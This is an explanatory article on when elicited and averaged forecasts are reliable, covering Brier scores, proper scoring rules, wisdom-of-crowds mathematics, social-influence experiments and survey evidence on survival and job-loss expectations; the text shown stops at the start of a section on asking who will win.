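# When asking people for forecasts yields reliable aggregate predictions, and whether it does so for AI developers' staff

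## What makes a forecast reliable, and how can one tell?

An elicited forecast is a prediction that a person gives when asked, usually as a probability, a number or a date. An aggregate forecast combines many such predictions into one, most simply by taking their mean or median. Central banks, companies and newspapers collect both kinds, on questions such as next year's inflation or the winner of an election.

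In its quarterly survey in late 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked 38 professional forecasters how likely US real GDP, or output adjusted for inflation, was to fall in each quarter of 2023. The average answers were 47.2, 49.4, 46.1 and 43.5 percent, according to the bank's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022). Real GDP grew in all four quarters, at annual rates of 2.2, 2.1, 4.9 and 3.4 percent, as reported in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP and the Economy* (2024).

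The outcome was consistent with the panel's forecasts. For each quarter, the forecasters considered a fall in output slightly less likely than growth, and output grew.

Anyone who wants to act on such an average needs it to be accurate and better than the alternatives. A bank that can get as good a number from a table of past downturns, for example, has no reason to poll 38 economists. Users also need evidence of both before the outcome is known, which in practice means a track record that somebody has checked.

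### Questions that have an answer

A forecast can be checked only if its question is resolvable, meaning that people will know the answer by a stated date under a stated rule. The Philadelphia panel's question qualifies because a published statistic settles it. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the bank asks for the probability that real GDP will shrink from one quarter to the next, not the probability of a recession. A committee sets the official dates of US recessions and usually announces them long after the fact.

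Even a forecasting question about a published statistic needs a rule for which estimate counts, because statisticians revise figures such as GDP repeatedly. The GDP growth figure for the last quarter of 2023 rose by 0.2 percentage points between its second and third estimates. When growth is close to zero, a revision of that size can change the answer to whether the economy grew from "no" to "yes".

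Forecasts on vaguer questions can't be graded clearly. Open Philanthropy's analysis *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that forecast true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

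### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when about 20 percent of the events to which she gives a 20 percent probability happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can easily have one without the other.

US output fell in 20 of the 143 quarters between late 1968 and mid-2004. This long-run frequency, 14 percent, is the base rate. Someone who had forecast a 14 percent chance of a fall every quarter would have been perfectly calibrated over the period. But those forecasts would have been useless to a firm deciding whether to prepare for trouble this quarter or next, because they were the same before a slump as before a boom.

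Suppose a forecaster says 90 percent whenever an event goes on to happen and 60 percent whenever it does not. She sorts the cases perfectly, but her probabilities are badly off. This fault is easier to correct than that of a constant 14 percent forecast, because a reader who has her past record can take 90 as yes and 60 as no. The constant forecast gives no information about a particular quarter, however it is adjusted, because it is the same for every quarter.

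The Philadelphia panel's forecasts have come close to the constant answer when looking far ahead. Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, graded the panel's average probabilities for those 143 quarters. The forecasts passed their calibration test at every distance, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, though Lahiri and Wang leave open how well that test detects poor forecasts. The forecasts did less well on discrimination.

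| Quarter forecast | Average probability before a fall in output | Average probability when output did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 56% | 14% |
| One ahead | 38% | 16% |
| Two ahead | 26% | 17% |
| Three ahead | 19% | 17% |
| Four ahead | 18% | 18% |

Four quarters ahead, the panel gave the same average probability whether or not a fall was coming. Lahiri and Wang also calculated how often a forecast user would get false alarms if they wanted warning of nine falls in ten. For the current quarter, they could treat any average above 25 percent as an alarm and would get a false alarm in about 16 percent of quarters without a fall. Four quarters ahead, catching nine falls in ten would mean false alarms in 91 percent of quarters without one.

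The recent answers look similar. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the averages for the next four quarters all lie between 20 and 22 percent, as one would expect from a panel that cannot tell one distant quarter from another. The late 2022 averages for three and four quarters ahead, 46.1 and 43.5 percent, are more unusual, because the panel's averages at that range never exceeded 40 percent between 1968 and 2004 and had carried almost no information.

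### The Brier score

The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. Write f for the stated probability, between 0 and 1, and x for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

Lower scores are better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the score used here.

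Suppose it rains on two days out of five. Ann forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain every day, which is the base rate. Ben tries to tell the rainy days from the dry ones.

| Day | Outcome | Ann | Ann's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain (1) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 2 | dry (0) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.3 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
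| 3 | dry (0) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 4 | rain (1) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 5 | dry (0) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.2 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 1.20 | | 0.34 |
| Sum ÷ 5 | | | **0.24** | | **0.068** |

The forecaster who says 90 percent before rain and 60 percent before dry weather would score (2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 5 = 0.22 on the same days. That is only slightly better than Ann's score, even though this forecaster perfectly separates the rainy days from the dry ones.

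A decomposition by another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, explains why. The score equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for discrimination. Ann gets no penalty and no reward, so her score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 90-and-60 forecaster gets the largest possible reward, 0.24, but a penalty of 0.22 cancels nearly all of it. Lahiri and Wang split the Philadelphia panel's scores in the same way. For the current quarter, discrimination subtracted 47 percent of the score that a constant base-rate forecast would get, and miscalibration added back 12 percent. For four quarters ahead, discrimination subtracted 8 percent and miscalibration added 13 percent, so the panel did slightly worse than the constant forecast.

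### Why the square makes honesty the best policy

Brier worried about forecasters who study the grading system instead of the weather, which he called "playing the system". The squared error removes the temptation, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and she states q. With probability p the event happens and her squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and her squared error is q². Her expected score is therefore

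p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can change only (q − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when she states exactly what she believes. The other term, p(1 − p), reflects how uncertain the event looks to her.

Other scoring formulas that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. Consider a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If she is scored on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when she reports 70 percent, but only 0.30 when she claims the event is certain. If the difference is squared, she expects 0.21 when she reports 70 percent and 0.30 when she claims certainty, so she does better by reporting what she believes.

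A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which a forecaster's expected score is best when she states what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other answer does equally well, and the Brier score meets that standard. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists began using such rules in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

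The proof assumes that a forecaster cares only about her expected score, which limits its use in practice. An economist whose clients dislike alarming forecasts, or whose employer profits from optimistic ones, has other incentives, and no scoring formula can outweigh them by itself.

### Random error and shared bias

Random error scatters forecasts on both sides of the truth, while shared bias shifts most of them in the same direction. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels much of the random error but does not reduce the shared bias.

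For example, the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* (2023) reports that the Blue Chip panel, another group of professional economists, gave an average forecast of 0.3 percent output growth for 2023. The ten most optimistic forecasts averaged 1.3 percent. Actual growth was 2.5 percent. The error did not come from a few pessimists lowering the average, and adding another hundred similar economists would not have corrected it.

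To test whether such a miss is part of a pattern, one can average past errors twice, once ignoring their direction and once letting overshoots and undershoots cancel. From 1993 to 2022, the Blue Chip average missed GDP growth by 1.0 percentage point in a typical year, but the errors nearly cancelled over time, to −0.1. For the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, the typical miss was 0.6 points and the average after cancelling was −0.5, so the panel erred in the same direction most of the time. A reader can correct for a bias that consistent, provided it lasts. This would not have helped with the 2023 growth forecast, because the panel's earlier growth errors showed no consistent direction.

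### Three ways of asking

An expectations survey asks people what they expect to happen to themselves, their firm or the economy. The Philadelphia survey is one, with an unusually qualified panel of professional forecasters. Others go to households or company managers. The organiser usually reports a mean or median that counts every answer equally, and respondents generally earn nothing for being right. Some surveys still let outsiders check individual respondents' accuracy. The Philadelphia Fed, for example, publishes each panelist's answers under a confidential number, so anyone can follow a forecaster's record without learning her name.

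In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and sells for 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of 30 percent. A trader who believes the true probability is 40 percent expects to gain ten cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders with more money or more conviction move the price further, so nobody has to decide how much weight each person's forecast gets. Traders who are wrong lose money to those who are right.

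In a forecasting poll, people state probabilities directly, and the organiser scores them once the outcome is known, commonly with the Brier score. Participants can often revise their answers as news comes in. The organiser combines the answers with a formula, which may give more weight to recent answers or to people with better past scores. The method needs a steady supply of questions that resolve, because the organiser can't score participants or weight them by past scores without known outcomes.

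### What one outcome can show

A single event can refute only a forecaster who stated 0 or 100 percent. Sarah Foster (2023) reported in *Survey*, an article for the personal-finance site Bankrate, that economists put the chance of a US recession in 2023 at 64 percent on average. Two of them said 40 percent and one said 100. The economy grew in every quarter that year, which counts decisively against the forecast of 100 percent and only mildly against the rest.

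The Philadelphia panel put the chance of a fall in output in early 2023 at 47 percent, which left 53 percent for growth. If a rival forecast gave growth 80 percent, one quarter of growth would favour the rival by 80 to 53, or about 1.5 to 1, which is very thin evidence. How much four quarters of growth add depends on how closely the quarters were linked. Downturns last, so the panel's four probabilities largely reflected the risk of a single recession. Those probabilities imply a chance of getting through 2023 without a fall that ranges from 8 percent, if the quarters were independent, to about 51 percent, if they were completely linked. The true figure is somewhere between, and one can't tell where from the averages alone.

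It takes many events to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives a set of events a 70 percent chance each, it takes more than 80 independent events to tell, with the usual statistical confidence, whether such events happen 70 percent of the time or only 60 percent. At one event a quarter, that would take over twenty years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) reach a similar conclusion about American presidential elections, which come every four years, in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. For an event that has never happened, there is no record to count.

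A score also means little until one compares it with the score of a forecast that was available without asking anybody. The Philadelphia panel's Brier score four quarters ahead was 0.127, which is much better than the 0.25 one gets by always forecasting 50 percent but slightly worse than the 0.12 one gets by always forecasting 14 percent. When an event is rare, a forecaster who always gives low probabilities gets a good score even without knowing anything about when the event will happen. Forecasters therefore often report skill, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the comparison's score. Skill is zero for a forecast that matches the comparison and negative for one that does worse. Ben's skill against Ann is 1 − 0.068 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.72. Lahiri and Wang found that the panel's skill against the constant 14 percent was 0.36 for the current quarter, 0.19 for the next,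 0.05 for the one after that and about zero or below from then on.

How good a forecast looks depends on what it is compared with. The base rate of 14 percent contains some hindsight, because nobody in 1968 knew how often output would fall in the coming quarters. Brier saw the same problem in a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting 30 percent each time, the true frequency of rain in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42, while a guess of 20 percent from older climate records would have scored 0.44. Forecasts can also be compared with "no change", which predicts that the next quarter will go as the last one did. Lahiri and Wang found that the panel beat it by a wider margin than it beat the base rate. A statistical model fitted to past data is usually harder to beat, because it can use some of the same information as the experts.

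In 2023, a constant forecast of 14 percent would have scored 0.02, against 0.22 for the panel. One year of linked outcomes is weak evidence, but the older record already justified, in late 2022, giving some weight to the 47.2 percent forecast for the coming quarter and very little to the 43.5 percent forecast for the end of the year.

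## Why does averaging many judgments help, and when does it fail?

At a livestock show in Plymouth, England, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 of the entries in *Vox Populi* (1907). Some competitors were butchers and farmers who knew cattle well, while others probably relied on scraps of information and whim. Galton took the median, or middle guess, as the crowd's estimate and reported that it was 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198.

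Both numbers contain copying errors, which Wallis traced in Galton's papers (*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, 2014). The ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. The mean, which Galton gave only in a later letter, was exactly right at 1,197. Individual guesses were much worse, with a standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, of 62 pounds. About a quarter of the competitors guessed 1,162 pounds or less, and about a quarter guessed 1,236 or more.

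### The average against its members

An exact hit takes luck, but algebra guarantees the mean some advantage. For any set of guesses,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses.

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The social scientist Scott Page named this old statistical identity the "diversity prediction theorem". Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150, so their mean is 105.

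| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 1,225 |
| 90 | 100 | 225 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 150 | 2,500 | 2,025 |
| Average | **900** | **875** |

The mean is off by 5, and its squared error, 25, equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts (900) minus their average squared distance from the mean (875). This always holds because each person's error is her signed distance from the group's mean plus the mean's signed distance from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, and the cross terms add up to zero over the whole group because signed distances from a mean always do.

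The mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, because the difference between the two is the variance of the estimates, which can't be negative. This holds even if people are biased or copy each other. It also holds for probabilities, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average of the members' scores. If three people give an event 20, 40 and 60 percent and it happens, their scores average 0.39 and their mean forecast scores 0.36.

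The mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the individual guesses, but this is a weak guarantee because one wild guess can make that average very large. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 99, 100, 101 and 180, the mean is 120. Its squared error is 400, far below the guesses' average of about 1,600, yet three of the four guesses are closer to the truth.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared the mean with individual panelists' forecasts in almost 10,000 sets of forecasts of economic indicators from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters. The mean beat every panelist in less than 2 percent of cases and most panelists in less than 70 percent. They conclude that crowds owe their reputation largely to selective attention to the successes. That may well explain why the ox example is famous. But a user who can't tell in advance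 which panelists will do better still has a good reason to use the mean.

More varied guesses make a better average only if the variance rises by more than the average squared error, though people also misread the theorem as a promise that variety always helps. If the 70 in the earlier set of four guesses becomes 50, the average squared error rises by 400 but the variance rises by 425, and the mean moves to the true value of 100. If the 150 becomes 190 instead, the variance rises by 1,200 (from 875 to 2,075), but the average squared error rises by 1,400 (from 900 to 2,300), and the mean moves to 115.

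Reia and Fontanari found that the mean of the Philadelphia forecasts of nominal GDP tended to have a larger error when the panelists' forecasts were more spread out. One would expect this if some quarters are harder to forecast than others. Wide disagreement among economists is therefore a reason to trust their average less.

### Shared bias and correlated errors

The theorem describes guesses people have already made, so judging in advance how good an average will be requires an assumption about the members' errors. Suppose each guess equals the truth, plus a shared bias b, plus a random error with mean zero and variance s². Any two members' random errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

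The mean of n guesses then misses by b plus the average of n random errors. To get the variance of that average, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r s², and divide by n²:

(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s²/n + (1 − 1/n) r s².

The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

b² + s²/n + (1 − 1/n) r s².

As the panel grows, s²/n shrinks towards zero and the correlation term approaches r s². The bias term b² stays the same because it does not depend on n.

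Ignoring bias, if the errors of 100 judges have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.2, their mean has an expected squared error of 0.01 s² + 0.99 × 0.2 s² = 0.208 s², where s² is the variance of each judge's error. The mean of about 4.8 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.208) would be equally accurate. Adding more correlated judges can't raise that equivalent number above 1/r = 5.

| Number of judges | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
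|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If there is also a bias, with b = 10 and s = 30, a single judge has an expected squared error of 1,000. Averaging 100 independent judges reduces this to 109, of which 100 is due to bias. With r = 0.2, averaging 100 judges reduces it only to 287, and even an infinite number of judges would reduce it only to 280.

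Shared bias and correlated error look the same on a single question, because both put most of the panel on one side of the truth. Distinguishing them requires many questions. The Blue Chip panel's misses on bond rates look like shared bias because they mostly went in the same direction, while its misses on growth look like correlated error.

The errors of Galton's competitors were probably close to independent and unbiased. If they were fully so, a mean of 787 guesses with that much scatter would typically miss by about 2 pounds, compared with about 31 pounds if the errors were correlated at r = 0.2. One contest can't prove this, because the mean of a crowd with correlated errors can sometimes be close by chance.

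### The popular conditions

The journalist James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with Galton's ox, and his book made four conditions for a wise crowd popular:

- diversity: each person has some information or interpretation of her own
- independence: people do not take their answers from those around them
- decentralisation: people can draw on their own local or specialised knowledge
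- aggregation: there is some way of turning the separate answers into one

Diversity, independence and decentralisation all help to keep the error correlation low. None of them guarantees a small bias.

A crowd can fall well short of these conditions and still be more accurate than a typical member. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member drawn at random. The draw may favour more skilled members. Their mathematical results suggest that even simple averages usually meet this definition, whether or not the members' judgments are biased or correlated.

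The formula above shows why averaging helps when the judges are equally good. A single judge has an expected squared error of b² + s². Subtracting the mean's expected squared error cancels the bias and leaves a gain of (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)s², which is positive unless r is 1.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that a crowd does best when its members' judgments are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one tends to be high when another is low. Adding a less skilled person who errs differently can therefore make the crowd more accurate.

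If two unbiased judges make independent errors, the second judge's typical error can be up to 1.7 times as large as the first's before an equally weighted average of their answers becomes worse than the first judge's answer alone. The limit falls to 1.3 times if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.05 times at 0.9. In a large panel, the average correlation between judges' errors can't be far below zero. For n equally variable judges it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 judges.

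But a crowd that beats its members can still be wrong. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson, Galak and Frederick studied American football fans who bet more than $20,000 against point spreads over a season. Under a point spread, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than a stated number of points. The researchers set the spreads too high, which made the underdogs the better bet. The fans mostly chose favourites, even when they knew the spreads were too high, and this bias grew over the season. The crowd did better when fans estimated the difference in points instead of choosing a side.

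Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the football data and agreed that the fans were biased, but found that the crowd's predictions improved on those of individuals in every version of the experiment. These findings are compatible because a crowd can predict better than its members and still be wrong, so outperforming them isn't enough for someone placing a bet.

Taking a majority vote is also riskier than averaging estimates, because averaging leaves a shared bias unchanged, while a vote can magnify it. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. The majority will then be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Independence makes the crowd less accurate here, because correlated answers would give the majority a better chance of being right by luck.

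Even for numbers, the method of combining judgments matters a great deal. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The answer was 198. The median of the students' first guesses was 170, but the mean was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which averages guesses on a logarithmic scale so that 10 and 1,000 give 100 instead of 505, was 174.

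Across all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 percent of cases. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77 percent. The theorem still holds, because a few wild guesses make the individuals' average squared error huge. The geometric mean is not always the right choice, either. For the ox, the ordinary mean was closer than the median. In Zurich, even the geometric mean was too low on every question, by 12 to 55 percent, and changing the formula does not reliably remove that kind of shared bias.

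### When people see each other's answers

The Zurich experiment mainly tested the effect of independence. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. For two questions they got no information about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's mean after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers. The researchers paid for accuracy in every round and nothing for agreement.

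When students could see other answers, the spread within the group fell sharply, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's answers. A range centred on the middle answer had to take in about one more person on each side to contain the truth than it did in groups that saw no other answers. Yet the students became more confident. A decision-maker who saw only their final answers could easily have mistaken twelve similar numbers for strong evidence.

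Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), gives the details. The 1,360 participants, recruited online, estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar, and answered three times. In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralised network, in which everyone had the same number of connections, and another 40 formed a centralised one, in which one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. Between rounds, people in the networks saw the average answer of those they were connected to. Eight control groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

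In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent, the average individual error by 23 percent, and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. The control groups' means did not improve significantly. In the centralised networks, the mean's error fell by 43 percent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away.

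The mean improved in the decentralised networks because people whose first answers were less accurate revised them more. In the earlier example, the guesses were 70, 90, 110 and 150, and the truth was 100. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean of 105, the mean stays at 105. If only the people who said 70 and 150 move halfway, the answers become 87.5, 90, 110 and 127.5, and their mean is 103.75. The mean is then more accurate, even though the variance has fallen from 875 to 264.

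The two studies agree on a good deal, though their titles seem to contradict each other. In both, answers converged and individuals became more accurate. For the Zurich data, the evidence of individual improvement is Farrell's later reanalysis, cited by Becker, which found smaller individual errors. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the average individual error must fall if the variance falls and the mean's error stays the same.

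The shape of the network can't explain the remaining difference. Every Zurich student saw the same information about all 12 members, so nobody had extra influence, and those groups would count as decentralised under Becker's theory. Becker and his co-authors instead attribute the difference to the size of the Zurich experiment, which their simulations suggest was too small to detect an improvement of the kind they found.

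Lorenz and colleagues recorded a slight improvement, especially in the groups that saw the mean. They attributed it to their choice of questions. Most students had started too low, and the arithmetic mean they saw was far too high, so it pulled them up towards the truth. Lorenz's team also counts a narrower range of answers as harm, because outsiders use the range to judge how uncertain a group is, while Becker's team considers only whether the answers got closer to the truth.

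The gain in the mean may not be reliable. In Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, the groups converged on their original mean without improving on it, though he could not rule out that the effect was too weak to detect against the noise. Individual forecasters still became more accurate, but that helps an outsider collecting forecasts very little, because she could have averaged the independent answers herself.

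Centola's (2022) review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralisation alone does not predict the result, which also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich murder question suggests how, since a group with equal influence that settled on its ordinary mean would end at 838, while a group that followed one typical member would end near 170, much closer to the true 198.

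### How many people, and which ones

Under the formula above, most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few judges. Averaging can remove at most (1 − r)s² from a single judge's expected squared error, and averaging n judges removes 1 − 1/n of that amount. Ten judges therefore achieve 90 percent of the possible gain and 100 judges achieve 99 percent, whatever the correlation.

After the first ten or so judges, finding people whose errors are less correlated helps more than simply adding people. If the judges are unbiased, the average of ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.19 s², compared with 0.20 s² for 1,000 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

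Large groups whose members talk to each other have a further problem. In real social networks, a few people usually have most of the connections, according to *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence*. The paper argues that a large, well-connected group will therefore tend to reach a consensus far from the simple average of its members' first opinions. Adding people to such a group may add very little information if most of them follow the same few members.

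People who never talk to each other can also have correlated errors, for instance because they rely on the same source. If 100 judges all follow one source and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average is only as accurate as that of 4.8 independent judges. If 50 of them switch to an unrelated source, so that errors correlate only within each half, the average of all 100 is as accurate as that of 9.3 independent judges.

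## What do expectations surveys predict well, and what do they get wrong?

People who rely on the same source tend to make the same mistakes. This matters less when a survey asks people about their own lives, because each respondent knows things about her health, job and plans that few others know.

### Living to 75

The US Health and Retirement Study began interviewing Americans in their fifties in 1992 and re-interviews them every two years. In the first round, interviewers asked them to rate their chances of living to 75 and to 85 on a scale from 0 ("absolutely no chance") to 10 (certainty). Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, compared the answers with a life table, which gives survival rates for the whole population by age and sex.

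Respondents put their chance of living to 75 at 64.5 percent on average, close to the life table's 67.7 percent. They put their chance of living to 85 at 42.7 percent, compared with 34.9 percent in the table. The two answers imply that someone who reaches 75 has a 66 percent chance of reaching 85, while the table implies 52 percent. Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, attributes such errors to respondents ignoring how steeply mortality rises with age.

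The answers nevertheless contained private information. The 183 of about 11,000 respondents who died within two years had put their chance of reaching 75 at 45 percent on average, compared with 65 percent among the survivors. The answers still helped to predict death after Hurd and McGarry controlled for smoking, diagnosed diseases, income and self-rated health. People also lowered their answers after a parent died, even though they did not rate their current health any worse.

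Two years is a short period over which to test a forecast about old age. In *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017) checked whether 6,758 of the respondents reached 75. About 73 percent did, while the average forecast was 64 percent. The individual forecasts had a Brier score of 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if everyone had said 50 percent. In a randomly chosen pair of one survivor and one non-survivor, the survivor had given the higher forecast only 58 percent of the time.

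The individual forecasts lost accuracy mostly because answers varied from person to person. If everyone had given the group's average answer of 64 percent, the score would have been 0.206, close to the 0.198 for stating the true rate. The average of thousands of answers was therefore a better forecast for a typical respondent than her own answer. A later version of *Who can predict their own demise?* reports that a life table using only age and sex also beat the individual forecasts.

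Women were much too pessimistic. On average they gave themselves a 65 percent chance of living to 75, and 78 percent of them did. Men said 63 percent, and 68 percent did. Yet Perozek (2005), in *Using Subjective Expectations to Forecast Longevity*, found that the 1992 answers predicted the direction in which official forecasters later revised US life expectancy, up for men and down for women. Respondents may have noticed something that the official forecasters had missed. But Hurd and McGarry suggest that men and women gave such similar answers because people may judge their chances from the deaths of both men and women around them, without adjusting enough for their own sex. Answers formed that way would have predicted a narrower gap between men's and women's life expectancy whether or not the gap was going to narrow.

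### Losing a job

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that older American workers' stated probabilities of losing their jobs also meaningfully predicted who later lost one. But households that had expected the loss cut their spending afterwards about as much as households that had not. Those that had expected it may have been unable to save in advance, or may not have believed their own answers enough to act on them.

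The answers are less reliable as measures of how likely an event is. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, compared Australian workers' stated chances of losing their jobs within a year with whether they did. Most workers overestimated the risk year after year, while some persistently underestimated it. People who were already unemployed were too optimistic about finding work.

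An analyst also could not correct the Australian bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because the average worker overestimated the risk of losing their job by more in downturns, and the gap had widened since 2013. A correction calculated in good years would leave the forecast too high in a recession, when a government most wants to know how many people will lose their jobs.

### Intentions and probabilities

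Surveys used to ask people whether they intended to do something, such as buy a car in the next six months. A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what the respondent knows. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Charles Manski (1990) worked out how much an analyst could learn from such answers in the best case, where people know their own probability of buying and say yes if it is above 50 percent.

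Those who say yes then buy at a rate between 50 and 100 percent, and those who say no at a rate between 0 and 50 percent. If 10 percent of people say yes, the share who will buy could be as low as

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 percent

or as high as

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent.

The range is always 50 points wide, whatever share says yes. A larger sample doesn't narrow it, because the missing information was never collected.

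The problem was familiar to market researchers. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), Thomas Juster pointed out that households with no stated intention to buy made most of the purchases. Each was unlikely to buy, but there were a great many of them, and an intentions survey could not detect a rise in their chances from, say, 5 to 8 percent. Juster asked for probabilities instead, on an 11-point scale from almost no chance to practical certainty. These probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases between households as stated intentions did. The economist Francesca Molinari and her co-authors credit this work and Manski's with prompting economists to put "percent chance" questions into surveys from the early 1990s.

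### Why so many people say 50 percent

When people can answer with any number, they use some numbers far more than others. Asked in 1992 for their chance of living to 75, 21 percent of Hurd and McGarry's respondents said exactly 50 percent. In the sample that Bago d'Uva and colleagues followed, 22 percent said they were certain to reach 75 and 7 percent said they had no chance, although hardly anyone in their fifties can be sure of either.

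Some people who say 50 percent are probably rounding from 45 or 58. Others may mean "I have no idea", as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) suggested in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*. In *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, Hudomiet and Willis (2013) interpret an answer of 0, 50 or 100 as a sign that a respondent is very unsure what her probability is.

Hurd and McGarry found that people who answered 50 percent died over the next two years at about the same rate as people who gave answers between 30 and 70 percent. This is consistent with people rounding their answers to 50, but they may also have meant "no idea", since people with no idea about their health could easily be in average health.

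*Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* examined six probability questions from the Health and Retirement Study and found that correcting for these habits barely changed the estimated distribution of people's beliefs, though answers of 50 percent did matter for some questions. On the question about living to 75, dropping everyone who answered 50 percent would raise the average only from 64 to 68 percent.

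People who answer 50 percent because they have no idea can greatly inflate the mean forecast for a rare event. If 80 people say 2 percent and 20 say 50 percent for this reason, the mean is 11.6 percent, nearly six times what the informed respondents believe, while the median is still 2 percent. It is therefore worth checking how much of the mean comes from answers of 50 percent before reporting it.

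### Asking who will win

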